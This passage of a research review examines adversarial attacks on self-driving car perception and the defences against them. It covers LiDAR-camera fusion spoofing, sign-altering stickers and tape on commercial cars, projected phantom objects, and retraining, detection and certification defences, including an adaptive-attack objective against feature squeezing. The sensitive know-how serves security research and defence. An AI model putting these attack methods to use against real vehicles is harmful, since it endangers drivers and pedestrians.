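Suppose an attacker targets both LiDAR and camera, and the LiDAR attack works 90 percent of the time and the camera attack 50 percent, independently of each other. If the car brakes only for objects that both sensors detect, it brakes for a phantom 45 percent of the time but misses a real pedestrian 95 percent of the time, because fooling either sensor is enough to hide the pedestrian. If the car brakes for anything that either sensor detects, the two figures swap. A third sensor with a majority vote would help, because the attacker would have to fool two of the three sensors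 to create a phantom or hide a pedestrian. Real systems weigh the sensors' confidence instead of counting votes, but they face the same trade-off.

A learned fusion model may also rely mostly on one sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine cameras with radar. Using recorded drives, they disturbed the images in eight ways, such as blur and the distortion from an extra lens, and the radar points in three. Moderate image disturbances caused severe errors in detecting objects and estimating distance, while false radar data had much less effect, especially on object detection.

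The team explains that the models depend heavily on the detailed camera images and filter the sparse, noisy radar points. This makes the models robust to radar attacks, but correct radar data can then do little to compensate for a bad image. By contrast, *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that camera-only attacks had limited effect on vehicles with several sensors and identified LiDAR as the critical component. An attacker would therefore want to know which sensor the model relies on most, and adding a sensor helps only if the model gives it enough weight to correct the others.

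### Keeping the sensors in agreement

The frustum attack can fool sensor fusion by changing only the LiDAR data. It works because a camera cannot measure distance directly. An object X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a horizontal position in the image proportional to X / Z. Halving both X and Z leaves this position unchanged. An attacker can therefore inject LiDAR points 20 metres away that line up with a real car at 40 metres. When the software projects the false points onto the image, they land on the real car, so the LiDAR and camera data seem consistent.

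Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack worked against six kinds of perception software, three using only LiDAR and three combining it with a camera. But the attack needs a real object in the right direction. A false car at half the distance must also be half the size to fill the same part of the image, and a radar would still measure 40 metres to the real object. A self-driving car that compared all three sensors would have a good chance of detecting the contradiction.

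An attacker has to deceive both the camera and the LiDAR to create a phantom object on an empty road. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose projecting an infrared pattern for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR. They tested the idea without building the equipment, by pasting pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded scenes and adding matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detection model detected 88 percent of the false cars and 83 percent of the false pedestrians, or 85.5 percent overall.

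This is weak evidence for a flaw in fusion. Khan and Hasan took the false objects from real recordings, and a good detector should recognise a pedestrian who appears correctly in both sensors. They report no test that changed the data from only one sensor. PointPillars, the network at the core of their model, was designed for LiDAR data alone, and in one example they attribute a phantom pedestrian to the injected LiDAR points. The false image may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the 85.5 percent.

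A real attack would be much harder. The infrared pattern would have to pass through the camera's filter and resemble a pedestrian, and the two false signals would have to arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds, so even a delay within that range could make the two phantoms appear in different places.

### Whether redundancy helps the attacker

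The review by Khan and colleagues, which includes an early version of this simulation, sorts the attacks in 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 into 20 methods, using patterns, physical objects or false signals. Only seven of the studies concern fusion, and three of those cover attacks on a single sensor. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests. False laser signals against LiDAR are among the most studied methods. None of the studies covers attacks that degrade a sensor gradually over months.

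Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the expensive equipment needed to attack several sensors at once. They also criticise researchers who find a weakness in one sensor for often recommending fusion as the remedy without testing whether it would stop the attack. The results for camera-radar models support this criticism.

The review also argues that attackers exploit the redundancy meant to make the car safe, but the evidence for this is thin. The costs that discourage researchers would also discourage criminals, who would have to keep the false signals aligned while the car moves. Attacking the LiDAR alone from 110 metres required a purpose-built tracking system, and the combined infrared and LiDAR attack has been shown only in simulation. The frustum attack does exploit the way software compares sensors, but it also works on LiDAR-only systems, so removing the camera wouldn't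 stop it.

The best counterargument is that an attacker may not need two signals. Khan and Hasan mention studies in which a single specially shaped object, such as a 3D-printed one, misleads a camera and a LiDAR at the same time. Such an object needs no synchronisation, so a second sensor would add much less difficulty. The attacker still has to find a shape that works on both sensors from many distances and angles, which usually requires knowledge of the model.

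On balance, fusion probably makes attacks harder, but how much harder depends on how the car resolves disagreements between sensors. A car with only cameras isn't vulnerable to LiDAR attacks, but it has no other kind of sensor to check a false image against. To measure the benefit of a second sensor, researchers would need to attack the same car in the same scene through the camera alone, through the LiDAR alone, and through both together.

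## Tests on cars on sale, and the record of incidents

Researchers find it harder to attack a manufacturer's own system than a research model. They usually can't read the network's outputs, so they judge an attack by what the dashboard shows or how the car moves. Published results range from almost certain success to almost complete failure, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the attacker tries to hide something from the car or make it detect something false.

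### Early demonstrations

The best-known attack in this field, a few stickers on a stop sign, fooled research models, not a car on sale. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla’s Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* says the stickers tricked "a self-driving car" into reading a 45 mph speed limit. But in their survey of earlier work, Wang and colleagues list no commercial test for this 2018 attack, known as RP2.

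In 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab tested a Tesla Model S 75 running software from 2018. The team first tried to hide a lane line by putting patches around it. The line disappeared from the car's display, but a driver would probably notice even the smallest patches that worked. The lab concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, perhaps because the training images included many broken or covered lines.

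Faking a lane line was much easier. The team stuck a few small stickers on the road at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, treated them as a continuation of its lane line and drove into the oncoming lane. A network that has learned to fill in worn lines may also detect lines that aren't there. The lab did not report a success rate.

Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes, a reason that applies only to cars with a driver supervising.

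The lab also switched on the car's automatic wipers by showing a pattern on a television in front of the windshield. The screen couldn't reproduce digitally computed patterns well enough, so the team tested and improved candidate images using the car itself. Tesla objected that drivers don't encounter a television in front of the windshield and that the wipers were not a safety issue.

In 2020, the security company McAfee tested an altered 35 mph speed limit sign on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read signs with a Mobileye camera system called EyeQ3. The cars read the sign as 85 mph when it carried four stickers designed to fool McAfee's own laboratory classifier. The team then removed stickers one by one, and the cars still read 85 when all that was left was a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

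The tape worked by making the 3 look slightly more like an 8, so an attacker would need neither the mathematics behind the original stickers nor any knowledge of the network. A person would still read 35, and a car with a speed limit map could have rejected 85 as implausible.

McAfee also showed that the false reading could make one Tesla speed up. When the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, the car adopted the false limit and began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both models sped up by 50 miles per hour. In McAfee's test, however, the driver braked well before the car reached 85.

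Tesla and Mobileye thanked McAfee but announced no plans to fix the existing cars. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such signs correctly, and a 2020 car with the latest camera version was not fooled in McAfee's very limited tests.

Also in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested cars with images of objects that weren't there. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. In a related experiment, described in *Demo* (2021), the team added a stop sign to an advertisement for half a second and played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. The Model X, with Autopilot on, stopped in the road.

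The team's website says that 125 milliseconds was enough for the Tesla. That may be a mix-up, because Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* gives about 125 milliseconds for the other system tested, the Mobileye 630. The Mobileye issues warnings and doesn't drive the car. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021) reports that a traffic sign projected from a drone also made it issue a false notification.

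The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's software braked for anything detected by even one sensor, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". The test with the projected pedestrian supports this, because the projection had no depth for the other sensors to measure. The stop sign test is weaker evidence, because those sensors can't recognise signs and the television displaying the sign was a solid object in the road.

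*Phantom Menace* includes the manufacturers' replies. Mobileye denied any flaw, saying its system "saw an image of a street sign". Tesla declined to comment on a car whose internal settings the researchers had changed to enable an experimental stop sign function. Because of that change, the stop sign result doesn't show how a customer's Tesla would have behaved in 2020.

### Hiding signs from four cars

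These demonstrations involved few cars, and the researchers could choose the attack that worked. Wang and colleagues instead tested existing attacks on several cars and reported every result. Only two earlier studies in their survey had tried printed signs or patches on a commercial car. Each study used a single car model, and its researchers confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once.

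The team selected three attacks meant to stop a car from detecting a real sign: RP2 from 2018, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. All three had already transferred between research models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them. On the original target models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better (84.5 percent, up from 60.5).

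The team computed each attack on two research models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, which gave 12 altered signs. The four cars were from popular brands and model years 2023 and 2024. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The team tested each of these five pairs of car and sign type with six altered signs, for 30 combinations in total.

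The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The driver started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 miles per hour, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which means before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign. The timing differs because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

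| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. FTE, the most successful attack in the original papers, never worked, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

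Three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often an attack works for any single combination. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But the attacks failed in 84 of the 90 runs, so the low overall success rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because it includes the sales of five brands, although the team tested only four models. The team lists five possible models to keep the tested cars anonymous. If the untested model was the Toyota, the share falls to about 19 percent. The estimate also assumes that all of a brand's models recognise signs in the same way.

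### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues investigated why attacks that worked on research models failed on the cars. They parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software remembers an object for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

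With such a memory, one correct detection is enough to defeat a hiding attack. The attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A fake sign has to work only once. If there are m separate moments, and the attack's chances at each are p₁ to pₘ, then:

hiding succeeds overall = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

faking succeeds overall = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

Suppose there are ten moments and the outcomes are independent. An attack that hides the sign 90 percent of the time at each moment hides it at all ten 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign that fools the car 10 percent of the time at each moment fools it at least once 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

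An attack that has just worked will probably work again, because the sign looks much the same from one moment to the next. The formula treats outcomes as independent, so hiding a sign is somewhat easier than it implies, and faking one is somewhat harder.

The number of moments depends on the distance d from which the car can detect the sign, its speed v, and the time t it needs to memorise a sign:

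m = d / (v × t)

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to re-evaluate the three hiding attacks on research models, with printed stop signs up to 30 metres away. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorising times of up to one second. The table compares the average success rate per frame with the success rate once memory is included. The transfer figures are averages over six models.

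| Attack | Known model, per frame | Known model, with memory | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, the success rates of RP2 and FTE fall to 6.6 percent or less, while SIB keeps about half its success rate. The difference comes from how well each attack works at its weakest distance. FTE hid the sign in 89 percent of frames within 5 metres but in only 3 percent between 15 and 20 metres, where the car would almost certainly detect and memorise it. SIB hid the sign in at least 57 percent of frames at every distance.

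### Why the failures are only partly explained

Memory can't fully explain the 28 failures. The car without a long memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the only car that was fooled had one. Ordinary transfer failure, of the kind seen with research models, must account for some of the results. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor.

The low speed of the tests also helped the cars. For example, suppose a car detects signs from 30 metres and has a memorising time of one second, and an attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign at each moment. At 5 miles per hour, the car has about 13 chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds 24 percent of the time. At 30 miles per hour, the car has just over two chances, and the attack succeeds 79 percent of the time. The attacks tested might therefore have succeeded more often on a real road.

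The revised measure can understate the danger in another way, because it counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. RP2 hid the stop sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs roughly 13 metres to stop on a dry road, even with no reaction time, so it would detect the sign too late. With a memorising time of one second, RP2's overall success rate at this speed is about 15 percent, but it rises to about 85 percent if only detections from at least 15 metres away count.

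A late warning is still better than none for a driver who is watching the road, but if the car stops by itself, the distance at which it first detects a sign matters more than whether the sign eventually appears on a display.

The study also did not cover night, rain or ordinary traffic, and it measured only the display. Wang and colleagues could not explain why one car was easier to fool than research models. They suggest that the car's maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or may still use an older network design.

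### Fake signs on newer cars

The team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, but its formulas predict that fake signs would succeed much more often. SIB also has a version that creates a fake stop sign. On a known research model, its success rate per frame was only about a third of the hiding version's. With memory included, however, the success rate is 87.6 percent for faking and 45.1 percent for hiding. In transfer attacks, the rates are 64.2 percent for faking and 12.4 percent for hiding.

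Some of the same researchers later tested fake signs on two unnamed cars from leading brands. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising. It adjusts each picture until a research model detects a traffic sign in it, and removes obvious clues such as the word "STOP" or the number on a speed limit sign.

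One picture imitated a Chinese 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a "Children Crossing" sign. The team drove each car past the picture ten times for each position, straight ahead or to the side, and cleared the car's memory after every run. A person in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97 percent of the runs.

This is the strongest published result against recent commercial cars, and it fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. But memory explains only part of the difference from the 6.67 percent, because DiffSign also transfers better between research models. A DiffSign picture of a stop sign fooled eight detectors in 83 percent of digital test images on average, compared with 17 percent for SIB's fake sign. Testing both attacks on the same cars would separate the two effects.

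The cars may also treat a wide range of round or triangular signs as road signs. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from a stop sign, people recognised it far less often, but the detectors still detected it in 82 percent of images. Driving the two cars past an ordinary advertisement of the same shape and colours would have shown how much of the effect came from the attack.

Of 121 participants, 21 percent thought a DiffSign picture was a real sign, compared with 90 percent for a genuine sign. Only 41 percent thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. Many drivers might therefore find it odd, but an odd picture on a van or a wall gives most people no reason to suspect an attack.

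Ma and colleagues recorded what the cars' displays showed, but not whether the cars slowed down. In simulation, a DiffSign stop sign made a car stop in all ten runs, while the older fake signs never did, because the car detected them too late to react. In a real car, the effect depends on how the software uses the sign. A false speed limit on the display may confuse the driver, and the McAfee test shows that cruise control can also act on it.

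In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They filmed a parked car with emergency lights and ran the footage through four open-source detectors. The detectors' confidence that there was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but repeatedly dropped when the lights were flashing, to below 0.4 in three of the detectors. The effect was strongest in the dark.

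This test covered commercial cameras but not commercial driving software. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector and caution that their findings may not match what happens in its cars. Tesla told them that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme.

Published attacks on robotaxis are hard to find. Researchers can rent a private car and drive it past altered signs on an empty rooftop, but a robotaxi goes only where its operator allows. Hiding a stop sign would probably do less harm to a robotaxi. As Ismail points out, a self-driving car that misses the sign can still detect crossing traffic and brake. But this doesn't protect it from a vehicle that appears from behind a building at the last moment.

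### Attacks, pranks and ordinary errors

It is not known whether anyone has caused a crash on a public road with an evasion attack, and the public evidence is indirect. In 2019, Tesla said that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by the research in Tencent's report. The statement covers only one set of attacks, and Tesla has an interest in the answer. In 2020, McAfee considered a harmful attack feasible but called its own work "highly academic at this time".

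Answering the question requires distinguishing evasion attacks from other kinds of interference. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They deliberately exploited the way the cars respond to objects, but the cars were right to detect an obstacle. Someone who smashes a sensor or slashes a tyre damages the car without misleading its software. If someone steals a stop sign, a car that drives through the junction has not misread anything, and human drivers are endangered as well.

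A strip of tape on a speed limit sign is harder to classify. If a teenager sticks it there as a joke and a car speeds up, the technical effect is the same as in McAfee's test. Only the intention differs, and a crash report is unlikely to include it.

Ordinary perception errors can also look just like attacks. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the system detected her about six seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it never planned a way to avoid her. An attacker might try to cause this kind of instability with a well-designed pattern, but in this case it arose without an attack.

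In an early Autopilot crash, a Tesla failed to brake for a truck across its path. Tesla, quoted by Electrek, attributed the failure to the truck's high white side and a radar signature resembling an overhead sign. The truck fooled two sensors at once, which researchers find difficult to do on purpose.

The emergency lights show how an attacker could exploit an ordinary fault. Feldman and colleagues cite 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a primary cause, and nobody had set out to deceive the cars. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told the team it knew some driver-assistance systems had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. The team bought its lights online. An attacker could do the same and cause a crash that would look very much like those 16.

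### What a lack of reports can show

Counting the AI Incident Database's entries on adversarial attacks would mix experiments with real incidents. Report 1519, for example, is a research page by Tencent Keen Security Lab that describes a demonstration in which nobody was harmed.

Crash totals, by contrast, include real harm but not its cause. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of autonomous vehicles reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024. If investigators had checked every one for signs of an attack and found none, attacks would probably account for less than about 0.5 percent of such crashes. Without such checks, the total can't be used to estimate how many crashes were caused by attacks.

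Investigators might also miss an attack. Nassi and colleagues point out that a projected image leaves no evidence at the scene. Tape can look like wear or graffiti, and a laser or radio signal disappears when the attacker switches it off. If the driver takes over in time, or the car merely stops for no apparent reason, there may be no crash to report.

Attacks that stay in place should be easier to notice than brief ones, because an altered sign or a patch on the road affects every vulnerable car that passes and should produce a cluster of similar errors at one spot. A manufacturer that collects data from its fleet could look for such clusters, and finding none would be good evidence that lasting attacks are rare. It would be much weaker evidence that brief, targeted attacks are rare, such as those in which an attacker waits for one particular car and shows it a false sign for half a second.

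Even reliable evidence that attacks are rare wouldn't show that cars can resist them. Criminals may have easier ways to cause harm, or may not have tried yet. The failed hiding attacks on four cars are better evidence of resistance, but DiffSign's 97 percent shows that this resistance doesn't extend to every kind of attack.

Manufacturers can investigate individual cases much more easily than the public can. Tencent Keen Security Lab found a function in Tesla's software that copied camera images for diagnosis and product improvement. If a car had saved such images before a crash, an investigator could check them for a sign that appeared on a billboard for half a second.

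## Defences and how they held up

Engineers can make the driving network harder to fool, check images before the network uses them, or rely on the rest of the car to catch a wrong output. Because cars are almost never under attack, a defence can make them less safe overall if it causes even a small loss of accuracy or an occasional false alarm.

### Retraining the network

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data, each with the correct steering angle, so that the network learns to steer properly despite the alterations. In its full form, it solves a min-max problem:

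minimise over w: the average over all images of [ maximise over d: L(f(x + d), y) ]

Here w stands for the network's weights, d is a perturbation within a size limit, and L measures the steering error. For each image, an attack looks for the perturbation that causes the largest steering error with the current weights, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The attack has to run again whenever the weights change, which makes the method slow.

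Deng and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. They computed altered images in advance with each of their five attacks, then retrained each of their three networks five times, each time adding a different attack's images to the training data. At best, the success rate of the gradient-sign attack fell from 59.2 to 39.3 percent on Epoch, from 31.8 to 11.2 percent on the DAVE-2 remake and from 16.2 to 3.1 percent on VGG16. But this was already the weakest attack. The other four still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against all 15 retrained networks, except in one case, where the rate was 89.5 percent.

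Training on images made by a different attack often worked best against the gradient-sign attack. The training probably made the networks slightly less sensitive in general, rather than resistant to a particular attack. In normal driving, the DAVE-2 remake's typical error rose by 6 to 10 percent, while VGG16 became slightly more accurate in four of the five cases.

Deng and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which trains a new network to match both the original's steering output and the values in its last hidden layer. This makes the output respond more smoothly to small changes in the image. With the best setting, distillation cut the gradient-sign attack's success rate on Epoch from about 60 to about 10 percent. It also weakened the attack that searches for a perturbation for each image, but it did little against the universal perturbations and the generators.

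*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the full min-max method to two larger research planners, UniAD and VAD. UniAD has five jointly trained modules that track road users, map the road, predict movements, predict which areas will be occupied, and plan a path. An image that disrupts the tracking doesn't necessarily change the planned path, so training each module against its own attack may not protect the car. The team instead perturbed the inputs of all five modules to maximise the sum of the modules' errors. Every 100 batches, the method gave more weight to modules whose errors were falling slowly.

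The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds. AutoAttack is a widely used collection of strong attacks.

| Planner and training | No attack | Iterated gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, gradient-sign training | 1.43 | 1.99 | 2.15 |
| UniAD, module-wise training | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
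| VAD, original | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD, gradient-sign training | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| VAD, module-wise training | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

Module-wise training clearly helped UniAD under attack, but VAD's error rose more in normal driving than it fell under attack. The retrained VAD's error was 0.11 metres smaller than the original's under AutoAttack and 0.35 metres larger without an attack. The training would therefore reduce VAD's average error only if VAD were under attack more than 76 percent of the time. For UniAD, the figure is 21 percent. Average error is a crude measure, because a defence that prevents one crash may justify many slightly worse paths.

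Oddly, VAD's retrained planner was more accurate under the iterated attack (0.89 metres) than without any attack (1.08 metres). The attack may have disrupted the other modules and improved the path by chance, or it may have been too weak, since it took only five steps.

In closed-loop simulation, a universal perturbation lowered VAD's driving score from 37.7 to 25.6. The paper reports the score after module-wise training as 35.4 in its table but 26.9 in its text, so the defence recovered either most of the loss or very little of it. Without the defence, the attack lowered UniAD's score by only 1.5 points.

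The training also takes a lot of computing power. For UniAD, each pass through the data took a full day on eight data-centre processors, and the team stopped after three passes because further ones brought little improvement.

### Detecting an attack

A detector leaves the driving network unchanged and raises an alarm when an image looks suspicious. Feature squeezing compares the steering output for the original image with the output for a simplified copy, and reports an attack if the two differ by more than a threshold. To simplify the image, Deng and colleagues reduced the brightness levels to 16 per colour and, separately, replaced each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. Both changes tend to destroy a faint perturbation but leave the road recognisable.

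With a threshold of 0.05 on the steering scale from -1 to 1, the method detected 78 percent of altered images and raised false alarms on 5 percent of clean ones. With a threshold of 0.01, it detected almost every attack, but the false alarm rate rose to 40 percent. At 20 frames a second, a 5 percent rate means one false alarm every second, and 40 percent means eight.

A car could wait for several alarms before reacting. Suppose it reacts only if at least 5 of the last 10 frames, which span half a second, set off the detector. If the detector's errors were independent from frame to frame, the car would react to a sustained attack within half a second 99 percent of the time, and it would react falsely about twice an hour. But successive frames look almost the same, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause many in a row. If false alarms came in two-second stretches, there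 would be 90 stretches an hour, and waiting half a second would not filter out any of them.

Ignoring the frames that the detector flags doesn't solve the problem either, because in a sustained attack the 22 percent of frames that pass are also altered, and the car would still steer by them.

Deng and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by monitoring the car's computer. The gradient-sign attack added 0.04 to 0.06 seconds of computation per image, and the attack that searches for a new perturbation for each image added 0.10 to 0.24 seconds. These delays are easy to notice when a new frame arrives every 0.05 seconds. Universal perturbations added less than a thousandth of a second, so this method would miss them, even though they are the most practical attacks in a moving car.

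The AD² detector by Sahu and colleagues compares the views of three overlapping cameras at two successive moments, whereas feature squeezing examines one frame at a time. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer then checks whether the camera views are consistent, and a second checks whether the scene has changed plausibly since the previous frame. The detector classifies the current images as clean or as altered by one of three attacks: blur from sound waves, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, or faint digital changes that create ghost objects.

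The detector AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per check. An earlier detector, CyberDet, raised false alarms on 2.5 percent of the clean samples, or one every two seconds at 20 frames a second. AD² could still raise many false alarms in use, because the test included only 1,780 clean samples. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.17 percent, or two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second, would have about a 5 percent chance of classifying all of them correctly.

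AD² had also seen all three attacks in training, though on a different simulated route. Sahu and colleagues tested whether a method trained only on clean images could detect the attacks. It partly separated the blurred images from clean ones, but not the images from the other two attacks. AD² may therefore miss attacks it was not trained on.

Another defence is to clean the camera images before the car steers by them. Sato and colleagues tested five ways of doing this against their road patch: image compression, fewer brightness levels, added noise, median blurring, and a network that reconstructs the image. Each method reduced the attack's success at stronger settings, but the car also began to leave its lane when there was no patch. At settings that did not harm normal driving, the attack still succeeded 99 to 100 percent of the time. Sato and colleagues suggest that this is because the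 methods mainly disrupt changes too faint to see, while their patch is a visible pattern.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A test without one shows only that the defence stops attackers who haven't heard of it or haven't adjusted to it. Against feature squeezing, an attacker could extend the objective that Deng and colleagues used:

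minimise ‖d‖₂ + J(f(x + d), f(x) + Δ) + J(f(s(x + d)), f(x) + Δ)

Here s is the squeezing step, and the new third term pushes the output for the squeezed image towards the same false target. If the search succeeds, both outputs are wrong by about the same amount, so the detector finds no difference between them. Rounding the brightness levels provides no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search.

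Deng and colleagues knew of a method that bypasses feature squeezing but didn't test it. The method took 20 to 30 seconds to attack a single image of a handwritten digit, which they considered unrealistic for an attack on a moving car. That is a good reason to rule out attacks computed for each frame, but an attacker can spend days preparing a universal perturbation or a printed pattern, and universal perturbations were among the most successful attacks in their tests. The 78 percent detection rate therefore probably overstates how well the defence would detect attacks by someone who knew about it.

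AD² hasn't been tested against an adaptive attack either. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can defeat detectors, citing Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten detection methods. They argue that an adaptive attack on AD² would require very precise sound or radio patterns, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible for two of their three attacks, but an attacker who alters the digital image doesn't have that problem.

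Zhang and colleagues did test adaptive attacks. Their attacks had access to the retrained weights, and three further attacks added perturbations between the modules, as the training method does. The most harmful of these aimed all its changes at the planned path. Module-wise training reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.0 to about 2.5 metres. The remaining error was about as large as the original UniAD's under AutoAttack. This test is harsher than a camera attack because the attacker can change the numbers passed between modules, which requires unusually deep access. However, a search of more than five steps might have done more damage.

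The ordinary patch defeated the image-cleaning methods in Sato and colleagues' study, so there was no need to test them against an attack adapted to get around them. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, tested their retrained models only on the car camouflage used in training.

### Proofs for a steering output

A mathematical proof can guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain size will change the steering by more than a certain amount. Within that size limit, the guarantee also covers perturbations designed by an attacker who knows the defence.

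Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a guarantee. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and combines the network's outputs. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) defines the result as the average output and notes that the method doesn't require retraining. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, use the median, which gives a simple guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation v and the perturbation's L2 size is at most e, the median under attack stays between two percentiles of the noisy outputs for the original image:

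lower percentile = Φ(-e / v), upper percentile = Φ(e / v)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. When e equals v, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If those percentiles are steering outputs of -0.05 and 0.07, no perturbation of size e can move the smoothed output outside that range.

Smoothing's guarantee covers only small changes to the image. In the worked example with 49,152 inputs, changing every value by two brightness steps gives an L2 size of 1.74. To keep the limits on the steering output at roughly the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.87, or 222 of the 255 brightness steps. Noise that strong would hide most of the road. With weaker noise, the limits are so far apart that they allow almost any steering output. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022)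 reports that smoothing scales to very large networks but describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as inherent.

Smoothing also multiplies the computation. A car that used 1,000 noisy copies of each frame would have to run its network 20,000 times a second.

Yang and colleagues applied smoothing to a network that estimates the road's grip from camera images. Their attacker makes a snowy road look sunny so that the car drives too fast. When the network sorted roads into classes, the guarantees covered perturbations with an L2 size of 0.55 to 2.26. In the worked example, perturbations of those sizes, spread evenly over the image, change each pixel by 0.6 to 2.6 brightness steps. When the network estimated grip as a number, the controller planned for every value in the guaranteed range. A larger perturbation limit widens that range, so the car has to drive more slowly and may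 eventually have to stop.

Researchers have done less work on smoothing for continuous outputs such as steering than for classification. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) used gradient information to obtain tighter guarantees, but demonstrated this on rotated handwritten digits, not road images.

A second approach, bound propagation, needs no noise. It starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a - b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and the next layer starts from that range. The final range contains every steering output the network could produce from those inputs, though it may be wider than necessary because the calculation combines extremes that can't occur together.

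The perturbations in such proofs are usually small. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), the properties to prove for DAVE-2 and for DroNet, a network that steers a drone, allow each pixel to change by at most two brightness steps. DroNet's steering has to stay within 10 degrees of its original value. A constant 10-degree error at the steering wheel would take the example car out of a highway lane in about 0.9 seconds at 45 miles per hour, so proving the same property for a car wouldn't establish that it stays in its lane.

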